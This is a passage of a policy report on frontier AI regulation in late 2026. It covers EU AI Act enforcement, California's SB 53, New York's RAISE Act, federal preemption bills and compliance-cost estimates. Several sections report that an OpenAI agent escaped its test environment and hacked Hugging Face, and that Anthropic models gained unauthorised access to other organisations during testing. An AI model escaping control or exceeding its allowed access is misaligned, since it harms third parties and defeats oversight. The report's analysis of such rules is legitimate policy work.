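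Europe's reliance on foreign models could have led lawmakers either to keep the duties on model developers or to delay them. Silicon Continent reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024 and Chinese companies 15, compared with three from the EU. Since European businesses mostly build on models from elsewhere, the duties protect them at little direct cost to European industry. But the same businesses would suffer if an American developer withheld a model, and Washington was threatening tariffs. Reliance may have made lawmakers more willing to keep the duties, but no official document shows that it was the deciding factor.

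The hacking incidents of summer 2026 became public after Parliament and the Council had voted, so they cannot explain the outcome. But they made it harder to argue that the duties for frontier models should also have been delayed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks and order a model off the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission called informal technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its formal powers when those discussions were not enough.

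The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August. Borak wrote that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

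The Commission sent some requests to developers of the most advanced models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how these developers protected models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These companies had failed to publish the required summary or to answer informal enquiries. Most of the first requests therefore concerned the duties that apply to every provider rather than the extra duties for frontier models.

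In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing. In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Both companies faced this formal scrutiny even though they had signed the code.

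Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, concluded that Europeans were unprotected during that phase. Regnier replied that the Commission could act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission's guidelines support his position because they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, but a court could still follow the plain wording of the exemption.

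In 2025, CCIA had opposed safety requirements at this same stage, arguing that many models in development would never be sold. The incidents weaken that objection considerably, because they show that a model can break into another company's computers before anyone has bought it. A rule that applied only from release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring companies. The whole office had around 125 employees in October, including those who promote research and adoption. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models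 alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, but its members cannot replace permanent investigators.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act still overregulates high-risk systems. It calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the duties without making them much lighter. Companies that found the requirements too expensive in 2025 will face largely the same ones in December 2027. This criticism is sound on its own terms, but it concerns a part of the Act that does not govern frontier models.

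Benifei and others think enforcement is too weak. Benifei wants the AI Office to have political backing, independence and enough technical staff to act quickly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calling existing safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". Soares also reports that in September Amodei called for a pause in frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Fourteen months earlier, European executives had wanted the EU to pause its rules.

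By October the Commission had sent more than 30 requests for information but had not announced a fine under these duties. Two months is too short to call that a failure, since the Commission must investigate and give the company a chance to reply before it can impose a fine. Access to models may be a more serious obstacle. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export-control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. If the Commission ordered such a model off the market, European companies that had built products on it would have to find a replacement.

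## State laws and federal preemption after the Senate vote, July 2025 to December 2026

The Senate's vote left the states free to write frontier safety laws. California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. New York enacted its own law in December 2025. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress kept trying to override such laws, but Congress had not passed a statute that did so by December 2026.

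### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, describes how the new bill drew on the report.

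The group mainly recommended disclosure. Developers know the most about the dangers of their own models, and the group compared them to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It wanted developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks, and to report serious incidents to the government. It also favoured independent evaluation of models and protection for employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law.

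The group warned against defining the scope of regulation by a single threshold or by company size. A small firm can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had shown, while a size test might cover a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Lawmakers followed the group's advice on disclosure and incident reports but not on company size, and they eventually dropped independent audits.

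### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Core duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
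| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model's risks by the time of release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the model | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
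| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in the developer's core duty. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate. Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own precautions, and the state can penalise it mainly for failing to publish documents, report incidents or do what its framework promised. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate. The main pressure in the other direction is publicity, because anyone can compare companies' frameworks.

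SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down its model. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could, but the September text does not include that either.

SB 53's revenue threshold addresses the complaint about start-ups more fully than SB 1047 did. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Yet the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, objected that the bill would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with only about a thirtieth of the threshold compute, so SB 53 would not have covered it even without the revenue test.

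The three groups also called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that fine is 0.2% of revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model whose training compute cost $100 million could have brought a $10 million fine.

Late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed what counts as a serious incident. The July text included any theft of a model's weights, but the September text includes theft, or a developer's loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so its escape would not have counted as a loss of control. It could have counted under a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but only if it had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

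SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

### OpenAI's Space Race letter

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the rules it was considering if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane repeated OpenAI's argument that state laws would burden American companies but not Chinese ones. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had impeded California's aerospace industry.

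Lehane also warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) said the law had made it dramatically harder to build housing in the state.

Neither comparison fits SB 53 well. California's environmental law requires public agencies to review a project before approving it, and opponents can sue to stop it. SB 53 has no approval process or waiting period, so it is unlikely to slow a developer in the way the letter implied.

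The offer to use the EU code also weakens OpenAI's argument about burdens. The code normally requires outside testing, which SB 53 does not, and the EU can impose far larger fines. A company willing to accept the code could comply with SB 53 at little added cost. Lehane's complaint about duplication was more reasonable, since filing similar reports with several governments takes time without improving safety. The final text partly addressed this complaint by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal laws or guidance that are at least as strict. It did not allow the same recognition for the EU code or for voluntary agreements, which a company could have signed without disclosing anything to the public.

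Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state rules, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It argued that without such a law, companies could have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

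That reasoning holds among the developers SB 53 covers, but the law does not protect them from rivals below its thresholds. As in 2024, Anthropic also supported duties that would cost it little.

### Did the argument change the law or its fate?

The competitiveness argument changed the content of California's law a great deal. The expert report could also explain some of the changes, since Newsom commissioned it and it recommended disclosure. But it can't explain why lawmakers removed audits and raised the revenue threshold, because the expert group favoured independent evaluation and advised against such thresholds. According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers made both changes "to address opposition concerns", and for the same reason cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

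The argument's effect on whether California would have a law at all is harder to judge. It probably helped defeat SB 1047 but did not stop SB 53. Both bills covered only the largest models, but SB 53 required much less of their developers. The governor might well have vetoed another bill with SB 1047's liability rules and annual audits, so SB 53 may have become law because the argument had weakened it.

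Opponents had also become less alarmed. In the parts of their joint letter that the committee quoted, the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet asked for more time to correct violations and better protection for trade secrets, but did not predict that companies would leave California.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

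Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's SB 53, removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also replaced the threshold of $100 million in computing costs with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an office to oversee developers.

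Hochul presented the result as a benchmark shared with California in the absence of federal action. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had therefore helped weaken a second state law, this time by making it more like California's. The complaint also became less convincing when applied to frontier rules, since a developer could now use much the same framework in both states and report every incident by New York's deadline.

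### The defence bill and the executive order

Preemption returned to Congress in the autumn. On 18 November 2025 Trump called on Republicans to pass a ban on state AI regulation, either in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, or separately. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that he cited AI investment as a reason for the American economy's strength. The attempt failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes, and Congress passed the defence bill in December without the ban.

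Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, before the Senate had passed the defence bill. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the order, begins with the competitiveness argument. It describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and says that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". It objects to 50 different regulatory regimes, which it says are hardest on start-ups. The only state law it gives as an example is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 would not take effect for another three weeks, so there could not yet be evidence that it had slowed companies down.

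An executive order directs federal officials. It cannot repeal or suspend a state law. That takes a federal statute, a valid rule from an agency to which Congress gave the power, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. The order itself directs officials to act "consistent with applicable law", so it relies on powers they already had:

- The Attorney General had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
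- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose broadband money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making some grants conditional on a state not enforcing its AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
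- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Each of these steps has a weak point. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law makes it harder to argue that a state law unlawfully burdens interstate commerce. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only if Congress permits those conditions. The FCC would need to show that its authority over communications extends to AI models. An FTC policy statement explains how the agency reads the law, but courts don't have to agree.

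The plan for an FCC standard was the most direct threat to SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. California had moved from a duty of care to disclosure partly to satisfy its critics, and the administration was preparing to challenge disclosure rules as well.

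State leaders in both parties objected. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that "an executive order can't block states". Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made the same point and added in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing laws.

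### Pressure without preemption

The administration had some success in the states without overriding any law. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and would have required large developers to publish safety plans. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, so his support for AI rules evidently hurt him little with Republican voters.

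Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices to the public. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and the state acted before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Governor Polis had doubted the law since he signed it. On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original would be preempted where it conflicted with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, and no court had settled the question by late November 2026.

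### From the White House framework to a House bill

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendations for Congress that the order had called for. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the state laws the White House wanted Congress to override included those that regulate AI development, penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, or contradict the national strategy for "global AI dominance". States would keep general laws against fraud, protections for children and consumers, zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

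Frontier safety laws like SB 53 regulate development, so the framework would have removed them. It recommended against creating a new federal regulator, and Mayer Brown's summary includes no mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers. Like the 2025 moratorium, the proposal would therefore have removed state safety laws without replacing them. Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium because Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with, drafted a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

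On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked it, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required safety frameworks and outside audits and, for three years, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

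Critics of the draft objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision in court against a wider range of state laws. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

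### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into several bills and introduced its rules for frontier developers on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties as developers get larger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the tiers, which are based on revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

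| Developer | Size test | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None beyond the compute threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess risks continuously |

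Spending on AI is a better measure than revenue alone. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue would avoid SB 53's main duties, but it would count as large under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on development. The federal bill would not count a retailer as large if it had huge sales but a small AI budget.

The bill is much stricter than SB 53. It restores the annual audits California had dropped and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Losing control of a model counts as an incident even if no one is injured. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had to ask a court for such an order.

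The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as good for competitiveness. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead, and Trahan said it would protect the public without slowing innovation. Houchin cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment. The claim that a patchwork of state laws hurts American companies was first used to argue for suspending state rules, but the sponsors now used it to argue for federal duties heavier than any state's.

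### Which state laws would survive?

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks from frontier models;
- outside audits and independent verification;
- incident reporting.

Savings clauses, which protect named kinds of law from preemption, cover laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchase and use of AI. Most of the laws that senators defended in 2025, such as those on children's safety, would therefore be much less likely to be preempted than under the moratorium.

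Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, but the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers them. A state could argue that a duty it enacted in 2025 isn't new, and a developer could answer that "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones.

The three areas also do not mention whistleblower protection, so that part of SB 53 might survive. They omit any duty of reasonable care or requirement to be able to shut down a model. Under this wording, Congress could override California's mild disclosure law and still leave room for some of the duties Newsom vetoed in SB 1047, though a court might find that those duties conflicted with the federal scheme in other ways.

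On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a new summary that changes Section 9 to floor preemption, under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month.

If federal law set only a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline even if the federal one were longer. Comparing whole laws would be harder. California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use but no audits, so it could be stricter than the federal act on one subject and weaker on another. The bill would need to specify whether courts should compare laws duty by duty or as a whole, and who decides which is more protective.

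### The case for one standard, and the replies

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. If state laws slow adoption less than CCIA assumes, most of the saving disappears. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging a rule that applies only to a few frontier developers.

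The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%.

Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, defended a national standard at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and might lead some services to withdraw from a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. The FRONTIER Act would not remove this difficulty, because its savings clauses protect state laws about minors.

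Fiefia replied that states were acting because Congress had not, and that Congress could build on the different approaches they tried. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state authority over subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. This division is fairly close to the July version of the FRONTIER Act. His main objection was to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, while Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date for preemption, which would make his worry more serious.

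Butler agreed that a federal law could provide consistency, but he wanted Congress to match the strongest protections in any state. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way, without a broad ban on state laws. Companies would get something close to a single standard, because states would have less reason to add their own duties. But that standard would be the strictest available, and much of the industry had asked for a light one.

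The floor would give companies less certainty, since any state could raise its requirements later. The practical difference for frontier developers may be small as long as states keep copying one another, as New York copied California. A company can also follow the strictest rule everywhere. The disadvantage would grow if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's, but no supporter of preemption has pointed to such a conflict between the frontier laws of California and New York.

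### Where preemption stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had not reached a full House vote by the start of December. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte had hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

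Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

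Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. Such a bill would do nearly the opposite of what he called for in his executive order. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act's duties are due to begin in January 2027. Scott Wiener, whom San Francisco voters elected to the House in November, will help decide whether to override California's law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he wants federal safety rules with independent verification and fines.

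## Evidence on costs, relocation and investment

SB 53's duties have applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been enforcing the rules for general-purpose models since August, so some of the predictions can now be compared with what companies did. Most of the cost estimates predate the rules, and the most quoted one covers a different part of the AI Act.

### The €31 billion estimate

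The European Commission published a cost study alongside its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote it with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They estimated that compliance could add as much as 17% to the cost of an AI system. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* applied that figure to "total AI investment costs".

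In July 2021, Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the same researchers as the original study, called this a gross exaggeration. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they had assumed to be 10% of the total. Even for those systems, the full 17% applied only if a company didn't already meet any of the requirements, and companies usually do some of the required work anyway, such as checking that a system is accurate. Mueller had probably multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment. Applying the 10% assumption reduces his €31 billion to about €3 billion.

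In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller answered that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. This was fair, since nobody could know the fraction in 2021, and CEPS accepted that others might challenge its 10%. But his own paper put only about 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors, which would cut his total to about €11 billion. The Act also covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students but not software that plans bus routes.

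The two sides also disagreed about small firms. Mueller wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought he had added its upper estimate of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for checking a company's own work) to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A company that already has such a system would pay much less. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission also rejected his figure. A cost of €400,000 is possible, but not typical, for a start-up with no such system and a first high-risk product.

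The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeated the €31 billion figure in its headline after the figure had been corrected, and put initial costs at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has since estimated that the EU AI Act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

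The 17% and €31 billion figures do not show what regulating frontier models would cost, because the study assessed the 2021 draft, which contained no specific duties for general-purpose models.

### What a frontier rule costs a developer

In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a group that favoured stricter rules, compared the cost of EU rules with the cost of building a model. The estimate covers the duties in Parliament's draft, which went further than the final Act for ordinary developers. The group assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries, and outside evaluators at $3,000 a day. It also allowed for some models failing their first outside evaluation.

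| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, but compliance costs are less than twice as high because much of the work is the same for every model. The Future Society estimates that paperwork costs €360,000 per model, a figure it took largely from the EU's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems.

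These percentages are probably too low, because the group divided by the full price of the chips, even though a developer can reuse them to train its next model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead spreads the price of hardware over its useful life, and puts the total cost of developing a frontier model at over $100 million. €1 million is about 1% of $100 million, which happens to match Philipp Hacker's rough guess from the same month.

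The Future Society also left out the costs of delay, legal risk and protecting a model's weights against theft. That protection could be expensive if a developer has to defend against foreign intelligence services. Even if the estimate for GPT-4 were five times too low, however, compliance would cost only about 1% of the investment. A developer that spends €5 million on a model has no such margin for error.

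In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to carry out President Biden's executive order. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that at most 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. President Trump rescinded the order before the rule took effect.

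The trade association CCIA (2024) wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, which it called too heavy a burden. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that CCIA and two other business groups said the estimate of 5,000 hours was significantly too low. It also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. The higher figure is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million model.

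In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assume for a lawyer, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $280,000. At $395 an hour for outside specialists, it comes to $1.1 million.

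Rinehart treats the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable. It could equally mean that language models are bad at estimating them, since nobody has checked their answers against what a company spent. He also used the bill's text from June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed a much milder final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). His figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the current law. Although he opposes the bill, he estimated a burden of only about one employee.

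No published study appears to compare the cost of complying with SB 53 or the final EU code with a developer's training budget. A training run at SB 53's compute threshold costs "in the high tens of millions of dollars", according to *SB 53 FAQs*. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so compliance costs of $1 million a year would be less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

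The estimates fairly consistently show that the paperwork and tests are cheap for the companies required to do them. None of them includes what companies might lose from product delays or pay in court damages.

### Where CCIA's $600 billion comes from

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates what the US government would gain by overriding state AI laws. Wagener attributes $39 billion of the gain to cheaper government contracts and the rest to extra tax revenue.

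To estimate tax revenue, Wagener starts with the official forecast of American GDP and adds an increase that grows to 1.5%, or about $660 billion a year, by 2035. He assumes the government collects 17.3% of this extra GDP as tax, then adds up the revenue from each year.

He took the 1.5% from Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a University of Pennsylvania study. Arnon's model, which has no term for state laws, compares an economy that adopts AI with one that has no AI. It uses the share of work AI could do, the savings on that work and the speed at which businesses adopted earlier technologies.

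Wagener's table nevertheless labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs" and the smaller one as the baseline. He credits preemption with everything AI is expected to add to the economy in ten years. That is right only if AI would add nothing to American GDP by 2035 if the states kept their laws.

The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. In his calculation for government contracts, Wagener instead assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20%. If preemption had that effect here, it would account for one-sixth of the gain from AI.

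| Share of AI's growth effect that state laws would prevent | Extra tax revenue from preemption, 2026 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| All of it, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion |
| One-sixth, from CCIA's own 20% | $94 billion |
| One-twentieth | $28 billion |

The 20% is an assumption for which CCIA offers no evidence. The smaller part of the estimate also depends on it. Wagener multiplies the 20% by a 15% productivity gain among workers who use AI, and assumes that contractors would pass all the savings on to the government.

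Arnon estimates, in an analysis he calls very preliminary, that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA expects more than that from preemption alone, yet it describes the GDP figure it took from him as the most conservative available.

Six months earlier, while Congress was debating the moratorium, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. That figure was larger because it used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth, not because CCIA had found new evidence that state laws slow adoption.

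Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Neither that projection nor CCIA's figure is specific to frontier laws, which differ much less from state to state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among frontier laws, built around published safety frameworks.

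### What happened after earlier rules

Better evidence comes from laws that have been in force for years. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the most studied of them.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young European and American companies before and after the GDPR took effect. The gap that opened between them measures the law's effect if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found 17.6% fewer deals in the EU and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. A later version, summarised in DCI's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, put the declines at 26.1% for deals and 33.8% for money per deal. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports the largest declines for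 new companies, companies that rely on data and those that sell to consumers.

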